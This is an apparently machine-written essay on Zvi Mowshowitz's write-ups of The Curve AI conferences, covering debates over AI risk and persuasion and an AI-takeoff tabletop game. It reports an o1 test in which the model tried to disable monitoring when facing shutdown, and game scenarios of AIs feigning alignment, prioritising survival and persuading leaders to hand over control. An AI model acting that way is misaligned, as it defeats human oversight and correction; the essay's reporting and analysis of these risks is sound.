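# Zvi Mowshowitz's account of The Curve conference and its AI debates

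## The conference, its purpose and the writer

The Curve is a yearly conference on the future of artificial intelligence at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California. Its organisers try to select attendees who disagree about how dangerous AI is and how quickly companies should build it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, attended the first meeting in November 2024 and the second in October 2025, and wrote about each within days. His first account, part of *AI #92: Behind the Curve*, is mainly about friendly disagreements, where he had expected a fight, and a tabletop role-playing exercise in which people act for governments, companies and AIs in an imagined crisis. In the second, *Bending the Curve*, he describes former opponents sharing many of the same worries and leaving some deep disagreements unspoken.

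### Mowshowitz and his newsletter

In a 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, Mowshowitz traced his interest in AI to an old online debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. They had argued over whether a self-improving AI would suddenly surpass human ability. Mowshowitz had expected a bad outcome by default ever since, but he left the problem to others because he thought he wasn't good enough at math for the theoretical work of the time. He played games competitively, worked as a trader and tried to start a few businesses. In 2020 he began to write regularly about Covid, mostly to work out what he thought, and found that he had readers.

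As Covid receded, Mowshowitz joked on Twitter that weekly AI posts would replace his weekly Covid posts, and his followers took him up on it. He recalled on Complex Systems' *Bet on it* that his reaction was "oh no". The posts became his full-time work. In 2023 the weekly roundup in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, already ran to more than 10,000 words. He wanted a reader who ignored AI for the rest of the week to be able to catch up from that one post. He also wanted to show his reasoning so that regular readers could build their own understanding. By 2026 he was publishing five or more long posts a week.

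In the 2023 interview, Mowshowitz said that he agreed with the accelerationists about almost everything except AI and the engineering of dangerous pathogens, and that he wanted fusion power, new medicines and space travel as much as they did. He also thought that year's AI models were almost entirely beneficial. He runs a one-employee nonprofit, Balsa Research, whose first goal is to get the Jones Act, a law that restricts shipping between American ports, repealed. This common ground helps to explain why he could get on with accelerationists in person.

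Mowshowitz fears AI that outperforms people at planning and acting. In 2023 he argued that people will give such systems open-ended goals, such as making the most money. More power and resources always help to maximize something, so a system better than humans at getting them will end up holding them. The obvious remedy is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or humanity intend. Mowshowitz thinks alignment is very hard and that solving it would be only the first step.

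He made that second point most clearly in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, an interview from August 2026. The host, Nathan Labenz, had asked about a researcher whose p(doom) had dropped below 5 per cent because training methods for alignment seemed to be working. (P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI kills humanity or takes the future out of its hands.) Mowshowitz replied that a 95 per cent chance of alignment puts a floor of 5 per cent under p(doom) and leaves the actual figure open. If failed alignment means doom, the sum looks like this:

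P(doom) = P(alignment fails) + P(alignment works) × P(doom even though it works)

The first term is already 5 per cent, and the second, which Mowshowitz thinks is large, can only add to it. If every AI did exactly what its user wanted, and anyone could download models as capable as the best private ones, the AIs would still compete for resources on their users' behalf. People who handed more decisions to their AIs would beat those who handed over fewer, and humans would lose control of events even though no AI had disobeyed. Escaping that competition would probably mean concentrating power in a few hands, which also terrifies him.

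Mowshowitz gave his most direct recent statement of his general position in the same interview. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had talked with him at the first Curve and has since joined OpenAI, had just written that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well". Mowshowitz disagreed, because he thinks good odds require far more than moderate prudence. He would expect a large chance of disaster even if people did everything basically right, unless governments and companies cooperated on a nearly unprecedented scale. His p(doom) was around 70 per cent, up from the 50 per cent he gave when pressed in 2023.

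Those figures are judgements, and I would be wrong to treat them as outputs of a model.

In 2023 he said that the exact number hardly matters between 10 and 90 per cent, because few actions make sense at one end of that range but not at the other.

### The worried, the accelerationists and the sceptics

Mowshowitz calls people who share his fear "the worried". He considers the more common term, "doomer", pejorative, and he likes a word that doesn't imply certainty, because someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe also qualifies. Some of the worried put the chance above 90 per cent. They also differ over timelines (forecasts of when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will arrive) and over how abrupt a takeoff would be. AGI is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own development and its capabilities rise very fast.

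Accelerationists want AI development to go faster, with few restrictions. Many use the label e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism". They usually argue that people have predicted ruin from one new technology after another, and that the predictions mostly failed. Others argue that a less responsible country, usually China, will build AGI if America holds back. In the 2023 interview, Mowshowitz most respected those who admit the danger but want to press on, either because they think a slowdown would not help or because they see no other route to progress. He distinguished them from a fringe who would accept AI replacing humans, a view he rejects outright.

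The worried and the accelerationists agree that AI will be enormously powerful, but sceptics doubt it. Casey Newton, a journalist who attended the first Curve, set out the sceptics' case in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024. They argue that language models predict text without understanding it and that making the models bigger brings shrinking returns, so the companies will never earn back what they have spent. Newton associated this view with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, and objected that GPT-4 had correctly answered the same prompts Marcus had used to show earlier models failing. Marcus replied that developers train new models on the published examples, and that the models still get slight variations wrong. He expected powerful AI eventually, but not from this technology.

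Milder sceptics take the "normal technology" view that AI will spread and change society slowly, as electricity or the internet did. Better models alone do not refute this view, since it is largely about how slowly people and institutions adopt new tools.

These groups worked in different places and had mostly argued on social media and in newsletters. Newton came away from the first Curve struck by the distance between critics who write about AI from outside and critics who build or study it. It is also hard to locate a disagreement in an online argument. Mowshowitz complained in 2023 that in a debate about AI one never knows which of some twenty unclear points the other person rejects, and that the disagreement often turns out to lie elsewhere. The organisers of the first meeting joked about this in the title of their sponsor page, *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, a reference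 to the standard length limit for a Twitter post.

### How The Curve works

The first Curve conference ran from 22 to 24 November 2024. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following among people interested in AI risk, advertised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 352*, with tickets at $100 for students and $300 to $800 for everyone else. The organisers came from the circle around Manifold (a prediction-market site), Manifest (a forecasting festival) and Manifund (a nonprofit funding platform). They planned for 150 people, most of them invited, and about 220 came. They had promised sponsors a mix of lab engineers, safety researchers, policy analysts, journalists and investors, including advocates of safety, slowdown, open source and progress.

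The hosts, though, had closer ties to the worried than to the accelerationists they invited. Manifund mostly funds AI safety projects, as its head said in Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025). Lightcone Infrastructure runs both Lighthaven and the forum LessWrong, where many of the worried first worked out their arguments.

The first Curve partly inspired the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank that brings together experts who disagree and publishes accessible analysis. Rachel Weinberg, who dealt with sponsors in 2024, founded it with Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman and Steve Newman. The institute and Manifund co-hosted the second meeting from 3 to 5 October 2025. *The Curve 2025* (Golden Gate Institute for AI, 2025) announced room for 250, and about 350 attended. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that the third meeting, from 2 to 4 October 2026,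 again drew a few hundred people.

The 2025 announcement also says that the organisers wanted attendees who differed in profession and outlook but all expected AI to be a transformative technology and would "engage constructively in discourse". Read strictly, the expectation about AI would exclude thorough sceptics, but the organisers were less strict in practice. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists Marcus and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, among the past participants. The requirement for constructive discourse would exclude people who argue angrily online, so the mood at The Curve is not a representative sample of the wider argument about AI.

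The organisers put conversation ahead of the programme. They encourage people to skip sessions and talk to each other, provide a roster to help attendees find the right people, and keep the venue open late. Sessions tend to be workshops, debates and interviews, and most speakers hold an office hour after a talk. The venue, Lighthaven, also suits conversation. *What I Saw Around The Curve*, by Eli Pariser, a technology writer who attended in 2025, describes it as a quirky cluster of converted houses, with many sessions in rooms the size of a living room.

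One track of talks follows the Chatham House Rule, under which listeners may report what someone said but not who said it. The organisers adopted it so that speakers could go beyond their public positions.

### The two write-ups as evidence

Mowshowitz published the 2024 account on Thanksgiving Day, four days after the meeting closed. It fills two sections of a weekly roundup, one on the conversations and one on the tabletop exercise. They appear between his complaints about ChatGPT's memory feature and an item on people who fall for chatbots. The 2025 account is a separate and much fuller post, with impressions of individual talks, replies to what other attendees had written online, and a passage on the food.

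Both accounts are Mowshowitz's own notes, shaped by the sessions and conversations he took part in. He mostly does not plan his conferences and takes conversations as they come, a habit he thinks he overdoes. In 2025 he tried to stay out of arguments about timelines, while Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, was heavily involved in them. The two left with opposite impressions of how many attendees expected AI to automate AI research. Neither is necessarily wrong, because several sessions ran at once and each man saw only part of the event.

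He is also a party to the dispute. He gives his verdict as he reports, and sometimes paraphrases an opponent's argument in only a sentence or two; he apologised that his summary of Lambert's was "glib". He is plainly fond of Lighthaven in both posts, so his praise of the atmosphere counts for less than his reports of particular exchanges. His remark that accelerationists were reasonable company is more believable because, as someone worried about AI, he is conceding something to the other side.

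At least two of Mowshowitz's 2025 sessions, on White House AI policy and on the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI, fell under the Chatham House Rule, so he reports what people said there without identifying them, and readers cannot judge how much authority the speakers had. He considers himself a journalist but follows rules he describes as kinder to sources than the usual ones, and he honours any request to keep a remark off the record.

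Other people's accounts make up for part of this. Newton wrote about the 2024 meeting. The organisers gathered short reflections from attendees of the second meeting in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, which also links to longer reviews and videos of the recorded talks. Readers can compare Mowshowitz's view of a recorded talk with the video, but they usually have only his word for the private conversations, which the organisers regard as the point of the event.

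## November 2024: friendly disagreement where a fight was expected

Mowshowitz went to the first Curve expecting to argue with accelerationists, but mostly didn't. He still enjoyed the weekend, met at least one person he hopes will be a good friend, and complained mainly of too little time and sleep. The event felt to him more like a normal Lighthaven conference than the confrontation the organisers had pitched, and he heard none of the opinions that make him "want to yell and throw things".

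Mowshowitz partly regretted not meeting the people whose opinions make him want to throw things. He had wanted to learn how to convince them, hear their best arguments and look for common ground. Regretting the missed arguments is a little odd, because those opinions are probably not the other side's best, and the calmer opponents he did meet were more likely to have good arguments. Missing the chance to practice persuasion was a greater loss, since persuading someone who is already reasonable teaches little about reaching someone who isn't.

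### Ball, Dourado and Anton

Mowshowitz said he had a good talk with Dean Ball "on several topics", but didn't list them. Ball writes Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, and later helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he announced that he was leaving the think tank Foundation for American Innovation to build a policy team at OpenAI.

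After leaving the White House, Ball told Robert Wiblin in an interview that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive in under 20 years. He called the use of AI for bioweapon research a real threat, and worried about how much power AI companies would hold if their market values reached $50 trillion. But he also said that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the public's impulses. That is hard to accept for someone who fears a disaster that leaves nobody to react. Ball's views may have changed since 2024, so the interview is only a rough guide to what he told Mowshowitz at Lighthaven.

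The same weekly roundup has a small example of how Ball argues. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent accelerationist, had said on Joe Rogan's podcast that the Biden administration wanted total control of AI and would allow only two or three big companies. Mowshowitz asked on Twitter for the most charitable reading. Ball suggested that Andreessen meant rhetoric that circulated in Washington in 2023 and had since disappeared. Mowshowitz thought this was rather different from what Andreessen had claimed.

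Mowshowitz and Eli Dourado, an economist who writes about technology and growth, discussed how much growth to expect from AI. Mowshowitz recorded only the subject, but Dourado had already published his doubts in *Heretical thoughts on AI* in 2023, where he asked what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. Computers, the internet and smartphones had transformed his working life, yet American productivity growth had been dismal for most of that time. He thought AI might follow the same pattern, and he checked by going through the big sectors one at a time.

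Land-use policy drives housing costs in large cities, and Dourado could not see how AI would change local politics. Even the internet had not displaced estate agents, who still took nearly 6 per cent of the price of most American homes. Regulation, public opposition and lawsuits delay solar farms and transmission lines for years, and transport has similar problems. He saw a large possible gain in medicine if AI could make it cheaper to bring drugs to market, but the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry. The one sector he was sure AI would disrupt was media, which makes up perhaps 2 per cent of the world economy.

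Dourado admitted that he had been wrong about technology before. As a teenager he watched a clip of a surfer that played at about one frame per second and decided that online video would never work. He added that he would have been right to say only that it would never contribute much to economic growth.

A related argument at the conference, which Mowshowitz doesn't attribute to anyone, was that much production is "O-ring" production, in which every component has to work and the slowest one sets the pace. The term comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a product needs ten tasks that take equal labour and run side by side. If AI does nine of them instantly, the product still takes as long as the tenth. Mowshowitz answered that the firm has still cut its labour costs by 90 per cent. He also doubted that those ten tasks were the right ones. People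 choose products and methods that avoid what humans do badly, so a firm with AI could choose different ones instead of fitting AI into the old process.

That reply works well for obstacles inside a firm. It is weaker against Dourado, because a company can't remove a zoning board or a lawsuit over a power line by reorganizing itself. The two men also have different kinds of AI in mind. Dourado was writing about tools that help people do existing work, while Mowshowitz expects AI that plans better than people do, which might find ways through politics too. Both do object to the Jones Act, a shipping law that Mowshowitz's nonprofit wants repealed and that Dourado listed among the reasons America is bad at transport.

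Anton, whom Mowshowitz mentions by first name only, came closest to the opponent he had been looking for. Anton disagreed with most people at such conferences much more strongly than Mowshowitz did, so it was Anton who spent the weekend surrounded by people saying things he thought were nuts. Online, Anton writes as if he will provide "that maddening experience we crave", but in person Mowshowitz found him "totally reasonable and great". Mowshowitz doesn't say what Anton believes or whether either man changed his mind.

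### Why there was no fight

The guest list is the simplest explanation for the lack of a fight. Casey Newton, the journalist whose case against AI scepticism appeared in Platformer two weeks later, had also expected accelerationists to clash with people who want to slow AI development. He thought the conference "came up a bit short" on that count. It was "long on existential dread", and he didn't think he had heard anyone say that AI development should speed up. He still found the conference highly useful.

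Newton's agreement matters because he had no part in the quarrel between Mowshowitz and the accelerationists, though he was not neutral about AI. He argued in the article that AI is "real and dangerous", against critics who hold that it is "fake and sucks". He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users as evidence that it was real, along with a file of uses he found surprising, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. His evidence of danger came from OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which included tests by an outside group, Apollo Research. When the testers set up a scenario in which the model would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 per cent of cases. Newton noted that the test gave the model free rein to be devious, but thought the result should still give people some pause.

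A writer with those views might have found the worried more memorable than their opponents, but he is less likely to have missed an open call for acceleration, which would have made a good story. What he heard is also consistent with Ball and Dourado being there, since a person can oppose early regulation, or expect little growth from AI, without wanting the labs to go faster. The organisers had invited people who disagreed with the worried, but apparently few who favoured acceleration, the view the worried find most alarming.

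Mowshowitz also said the calm was partly his own "fault or choice" for not pushing harder. This could explain why his own conversations stayed friendly, but it can't explain why Newton's weekend was calm too, since Newton was there as a reporter and had good reason to look for arguments.

People may also be milder face to face. Anton is the best evidence for this, because Mowshowitz could compare how he behaved online and in person. A year later, in *Bending the Curve*, Mowshowitz again wrote that accelerationists and people worried about AI "mostly get along" at Lighthaven. But meeting in person seems to change the tone more than the opinions. Anton still thought that much of what he heard was nuts, and Mowshowitz still found plenty to disagree with. Meeting in person could make accelerationists argue more politely, but it wouldn't explain why Newton heard nobody make their case at all,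 so the guest list was probably the main reason there was no fight.

### The argument about persuasion

Mowshowitz was most frustrated by a conversation with people who took AGI at least somewhat seriously but believed that humans are already at or near the limit of persuasion. In their view, even a very advanced AI could not become much better at convincing people, or at least not of things against their interests. This matters to people worried about AI because an AI that could talk its operators into anything would not need to escape their control by force.

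Mowshowitz found the claim so absurd that he hardly knew where to start. He began with the best human persuaders, who prove that their level of skill is possible. He then imagined an AI that can imitate them and has advantages no human has: it reads every detail of the listener's reactions correctly, has a huge store of knowledge and unlimited time to think before each reply, and never makes a stupid or emotional mistake. It could also rehearse its remarks on a simulated human using Monte Carlo tree search, a method game-playing programs use to play out many possible continuations and choose the move that tends to lead to the best results.

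Mowshowitz thought each of these should help at least a little, so the result should be better than any human persuader, "a persuasion monster". The only open question, he thought, was when this ability would arrive relative to others. He admitted that his attempts to argue this were "highly unpersuasive".

The argument does show that the best human persuader is unlikely to be at the exact limit of what is possible. The other side disputed how much room there is above that level, which the argument doesn't establish. A chess program gains enormously from searching ahead because the rules determine exactly what each move does. Simulating a listener helps only if the simulation reacts as the real person would. Real listeners can also walk away, ask a friend or refuse to trust anything an AI tells them. If most resistance to persuasion comes from the listener's situation, a more skilful speaker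 may gain little.

One reader replied to the post by citing an older exchange between the blogger nostalgebraist and Scott Alexander. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI as good at building a cult as L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that one could become a "super-Hubbard" who attracted people with no inclination to join cults.

Alexander thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who claims that the most extreme case seen so far is the limit. He suggested that Socrates might have concluded from the weather in Athens that nothing could get colder than about 40 degrees Fahrenheit. Scientists found the real limit, absolute zero, through experiment and theory, and nobody has done the equivalent for persuasion. Alexander also denied that Hubbard held the human record for persuasion. Hitler joined a party of 55 members and was dictator of Germany about ten years later. Alexander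 ranked Muhammad, who began by converting his own family, even higher as a builder of movements.

The temperature analogy is the stronger half of this reply because it shows how little the best case on record tells us about a limit. The historical examples help less. They show that Hubbard was not the human maximum, but they are all human, and their success involved luck, organisation and armed force as well as persuasion. Alexander anticipated part of this objection when he wrote that plenty of countries have had racism and discontent, and there has been only one Hitler. But if such a career needs both rare talent and rare circumstances, talent alone would not let an AI repeat it at will.

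Later experiments support Mowshowitz on the narrower point. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Philipp Schoenegger et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was better than paid human persuaders at steering quiz-takers towards both right and wrong answers, even though wrong answers cost the quiz-takers money. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and found that extra training could make them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but often less accurate. The stakes in both studies were low and the human persuaders in the quiz were not great orators, so a persuasion monster is still a prediction.

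### Yudkowsky's session and the journalists

Mowshowitz also disagreed with an ally. He attended a question-and-answer session with Eliezer Yudkowsky called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later used for a book. Newton was there too, and on Hard Fork, the podcast he hosts with Kevin Roose, he picked it as the most memorable session he attended. The audience fired questions at Yudkowsky for about an hour. Yudkowsky sees almost no scenario in which people build a superintelligence and come out unharmed, so he thinks they should not build one. Newton placed him at one extreme of the debate but credited him with seeing many of the problems early.

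Mowshowitz came away noticing how much his model differs from Yudkowsky's. He didn't spell out the differences, but his other remarks suggest one. Elsewhere in the roundup he called it a serious mistake to conclude that technical alignment is very doable, but he allowed that the conclusion could turn out to be right, which leaves more hope than Yudkowsky offers. Much of his fear concerns what happens after technical alignment is solved, when obedient AIs compete on behalf of their users. Someone who rejects Yudkowsky's argument would therefore still need to answer Mowshowitz's.

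The session also made him wonder how Yudkowsky could explain himself better, and he learned that people were already working on this. His own failure over persuasion gave him reason to expect it to be hard.

The conference had a panel on journalism, followed by a small discussion about how to deal with reporters. Mowshowitz found that "real journalists", a group from which he wryly excluded himself, had very different ideas from his about what a writer owes to sources and subjects. He did not report their side. Under the usual newsroom convention, a remark is off the record only if both people agree on that before the source makes it, while Mowshowitz honours such a request whenever it comes. Without the convention, a politician could take back any awkward answer after giving it. His rule suits a conference where people try out half-formed thoughts over dinner, but it also means that his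 readers may never hear the most revealing ones. He still advised some caution, joking at the end of the roundup that nobody should have said anything at the conference that they wouldn't tell a Chinese spy.

His two highlights of the weekend were a new paper, still under embargo when he wrote, and the tabletop exercise.

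## November 2024: the AI takeoff exercise

Daniel Kokotajlo, who designed the tabletop exercise, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. He left in 2024, refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, and called on AI companies to be more open. He was also known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, his detailed 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI. In his April 2025 post *AI 2027 Dwarkesh's Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott*, Mowshowitz called the forecast remarkably accurate given how hard such predictions are. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit.

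Players in the exercise act out an AI takeoff. The version at The Curve was set in 2026. Mowshowitz found it fun and educational, and recommended it to anyone who gets the chance to play.

### Roles, rounds and dice

AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a later version of the exercise, which takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. The designers have run the exercise more than 30 times, with players from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as congressional staffers and journalists. At the start, an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human. China has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and is running its own copy. Research is speeding up on both sides. The designers start there because they think major governments probably won't intervene earlier, and will consider extreme moves soon afterwards.

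Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one of these later runs. A dozen people sat around a conference table with a facilitator from Kokotajlo's team. Separate players took the roles of the US President and his Chief of Staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months, so a four-hour game fits at most eight rounds, or roughly two years. Adler played the AI, which became more capable every round, including at training its own successors.

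Adler first rolled dice to set the AI's values. The designers leave this to chance because they believe nobody yet knows how to align an AI, so the first powerful AIs might have good values or bad ones. The roll went badly for the humans. Adler's AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

The human players may not know what the AI rolled. In another run, the Western AI was aligned but kept announcing that it was holding back its abilities. This horrified the players on its own side, who took it as proof of misalignment. The AI's player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

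Mowshowitz thought the AI was the hardest role. Adler said his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. The facilitator has a similar problem, having to decide within minutes whether a player's clever idea would have worked. One player in a later run found this frustrating and wished the rulings were more realistic.

### Mowshowitz as Altman, then Musk

Two groups played the exercise at The Curve. Mowshowitz played OpenAI in the first group, which played outside. He tried to do what he thought its chief executive, Sam Altman, would do, assuming Altman would have full control of the company by then. Later in the game, the American AI efforts merged into one project, and a die roll settled the struggle over who would run it. Mowshowitz lost and ended up playing Elon Musk.

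Playing Altman, Mowshowitz paid little attention to alignment because he didn't think Altman would. He still gave the alignment team basically what it insisted on and took its worries seriously, which he felt was generous. At one point he and others tried to raise those worries with the President, but the woman playing Trump was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. Mowshowitz enjoyed the realism. The player for "NATO and US Allies" kept pointing out how irrelevant those countries had made themselves, which became a running joke.

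The players got a pause at the end, but it was too loose to work. Mowshowitz doubted that a strict one would have helped by then, since the AIs would presumably have prevented it.

The players got a good ending anyway because a dice roll gave the AIs "true morality". Mowshowitz considered this close to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. He thought misalignment was a far more likely result in such a scenario if developers made some effort at alignment but not an extraordinary one. With misaligned AIs, he wrote, this game would have ended badly one way or another. He gave the players a little credit for not ruining things, which they could have done even with benevolent AIs.

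Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, played the AIs in the first game and wrote a summary of it. Mowshowitz replied, "Yes, they will all delegate to the AIs", and this became the first of three lessons he drew from that game. Anton, the sharpest dissenter Mowshowitz met that weekend, played the AIs in the second game and posted his own report.

### Handing control to the AIs

To gain control, the AIs only had to seem helpful and aligned, and didn't have to manipulate anyone. If two companies are racing and one speeds up by letting its AI run the research and plan the strategy, the other has to do the same or lose. An aligned AI will be helpful at this stage, and a misaligned one has good reason to be, because people will then give it more control. Neither company can safely stop to find out which kind it has. The only way out Mowshowitz saw was for everyone to agree not to hand over control.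 He had known about this pressure before he played, but it was stronger than he had realised.

The lesson adds to his older argument about competition between obedient AIs, because in the game competition also left people too little time to find out whether their AIs were obedient. Testing may not be enough either. In a later run, the AI sought power but kept to certain ethical limits. The American labs missed the problem because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway.

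Players of Intelligence Rising, a separate game that Mowshowitz also recommends, have run into similar trouble. Academics have been developing the game since 2019, and its players act as government leaders and company executives. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), experience with the game supports the fear that runaway competition will drive the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. In a 2025 paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the facilitators' experience of 43 games and found that players often reached international agreements that proved fragile. Because different designers got a similar result, the first lesson is less likely to be a quirk of Kokotajlo's rules. But both games put rivals in a race, which must account for some of the recklessness.

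The outcome also depends on who is playing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left. So people differ in how much pressure they feel to race, and a group that already fears a race may not be typical. Mowshowitz wanted to watch people with national-security experience play Kokotajlo's game. He had heard that the one time people somewhat like that played it, the game was "rather hopeful in key ways", and he wondered whether that would happen again.

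### Wins thrown away and losses rescued

Mowshowitz's second lesson was that players should worry about ruining futures that would otherwise go well, as well as about rescuing those that would go badly. He gave no figures, but some invented ones make the point easier to see. Imagine 100 possible futures, of which 40 would go well if nobody spoiled them. If the players ruin a quarter of those, they lose 10 good futures. To make up for that, they would have to rescue one in six of the other 60:

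Good futures = 40 × 3/4 + 60 × 1/6 = 30 + 10 = 40

All that rescuing only gets them back to where they started.

Mowshowitz recognised that the result depends heavily on how many futures would go well by default. If only 10 in 100 would, ruining a quarter of them loses 2.5, and the players can make that up by rescuing one in 36 of the other 90. These numbers are closer to his own view of such a scenario, so for him rescuing bad futures should still matter more than protecting good ones. Yet the game he played was one of the lucky ones, where the main job was to avoid a disaster unrelated to misaligned AI. The AI Futures Project reports cyberattacks in every run, invasions of Taiwan in some and a full world war in a few.

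Players also have to choose without knowing whether the AIs are benevolent. Trusting them quickly might be the best move if they are and the worst if they aren't.

Mowshowitz saw two good responses to a losing position: turn it around and win, or recognise that you can't win and halt the game. A reader suggested a third, losing less badly. Even if humans are going to lose control, they might avoid AIs that are spiteful or prone to fighting other AIs. The reader admitted it might be impossible to tell which kinds of loss are worse.

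### When the AIs learn to persuade

The third lesson was that the outcome depends a lot on when particular abilities appear, especially superhuman persuasion, which some people at The Curve had told Mowshowitz was impossible. An AI that gains this ability early can influence presidents and chief executives while they still have the power to shut it down. If it gains the ability later, they have more time to notice a problem and agree on a pause.

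A player in a later run concluded that an AI could effectively take over through persuasion even before it became superhumanly persuasive. By then everyone important needed AI advisers, and the AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals. But the player wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. Playing the game can't settle that, because the people running it have to decide beforehand how persuasive the AIs are.

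Other assumptions matter just as much. The same player had taken part in two runs. In one, an American government that was unusually competent and worried about AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily. The United States had more computing power and influence, so China had little to offer an American side that didn't care about the risk. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, though the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

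The share of good endings across 30 runs would therefore be a poor estimate of the real odds. The exercise is more useful for showing which choices tempt people once they have a role and a rival. Mowshowitz cares about alignment more than almost anything else, yet he gave it little attention when playing Altman. This is good evidence of how the role felt to play, but it depends on his idea of Altman, who might behave quite differently.

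Players also come up with possibilities that a forecaster might miss. In one run, every AI was misaligned and refused to build a more powerful successor because it didn't think it could control one.

### From the game to *AI 2027*

In April 2025, about five months after the games at The Curve, Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superintelligence might arrive. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. The AI Futures Project says that about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people informed the scenario. The writers worked through it one period at a time to an ending, then scrapped it and did it again. After finishing a first ending, they added a more hopeful one starting from roughly the same premises.

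The two endings split in 2027, when a company that has automated its AI research finds tentative evidence that its AI is misaligned. In one, the company applies a superficial fix, the AI keeps pretending to be aligned, and everyone dies. In the other, the company rebuilds from an earlier system, using methods meant to keep the AI's written reasoning faithful to its actual thinking. This takes a few months longer and works. China is racing in both endings. The successful delay resembles the late pause in Mowshowitz's game but ends better, and the writers acknowledge that it depends on some fortunate assumptions.

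Mowshowitz praised *AI 2027* for giving people something concrete to disagree with. He had ties to the project, having played the game, commented on the website before publication, and ranked the project as his top charity when he was a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He had disagreements with the scenario but left them out of that post.

The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, and Alexander gave only about a 20 per cent chance that things would move that fast. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) put his median for fully automated coding in mid-2028. By mid-2026 he expected full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. That is about two years after the takeoff the players at The Curve had imagined. The labs had delegated part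 of that research to AI by 2026. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works*, Mowshowitz described AI's role in improving itself as steadily increasing and said it felt like "the middle".

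## October 2025 and after: shared worries and unspoken disagreements

In *Bending the Curve*, his account of the second meeting, Mowshowitz wrote that the year before, "we were debating tradeoffs." By October 2025, he thought, those worried about AI and the accelerationists at Lighthaven mostly backed the same next steps. They still disagreed about superintelligence, but so few policies had any chance of passing that both sides could usually agree on which were better. The only cost he could see was to the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

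### Why the two sides wanted the same things

Mowshowitz blamed several pressures for narrowing the choices. Real and perceived threats from China made it hard to argue for restraining American companies. Nvidia and the big technology companies that oppose regulation had gained enormous political influence. Competition between AI developers had intensified, and the whole economy increasingly depended on their spending.

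In a session on White House policy, for example, one speaker said that if America lost on AI, it would probably be because it had too little electricity, failed to attract the best researchers or sold away its advantage in chips. Mowshowitz thought the government seemed determined to make all three mistakes. It was cancelling solar, wind and battery projects, restricting the supply of talent and debating whether to sell Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China.

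Accelerationists and people worried about AI can both oppose the chip sales without agreeing on much else. Worried people have more difficulty supporting an increase in electricity or researchers, because either would also help American labs build dangerous systems sooner. To support one, they have to think that losing the lead to China would be worse.

Eli Pariser, the technology writer who attended in 2025 and 2026, also found a fairly bipartisan consensus among the policy elite. But he reported that Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others were launching a $100 million political fund to fight AI regulation, while people newly rich from AI were putting large sums into safety. So the truce Mowshowitz described probably held among the people who came to Lighthaven but not between the two movements.

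He also did not think the agreed steps would be enough. Unless AI turns out to be a normal technology, he expected people would eventually have to accept international coordination or another measure with major downsides, or lose control of the future. By August 2026 he was on The Cognitive Revolution discussing one such measure, a deliberate limit on the pace of frontier development.

### The pin-board poll

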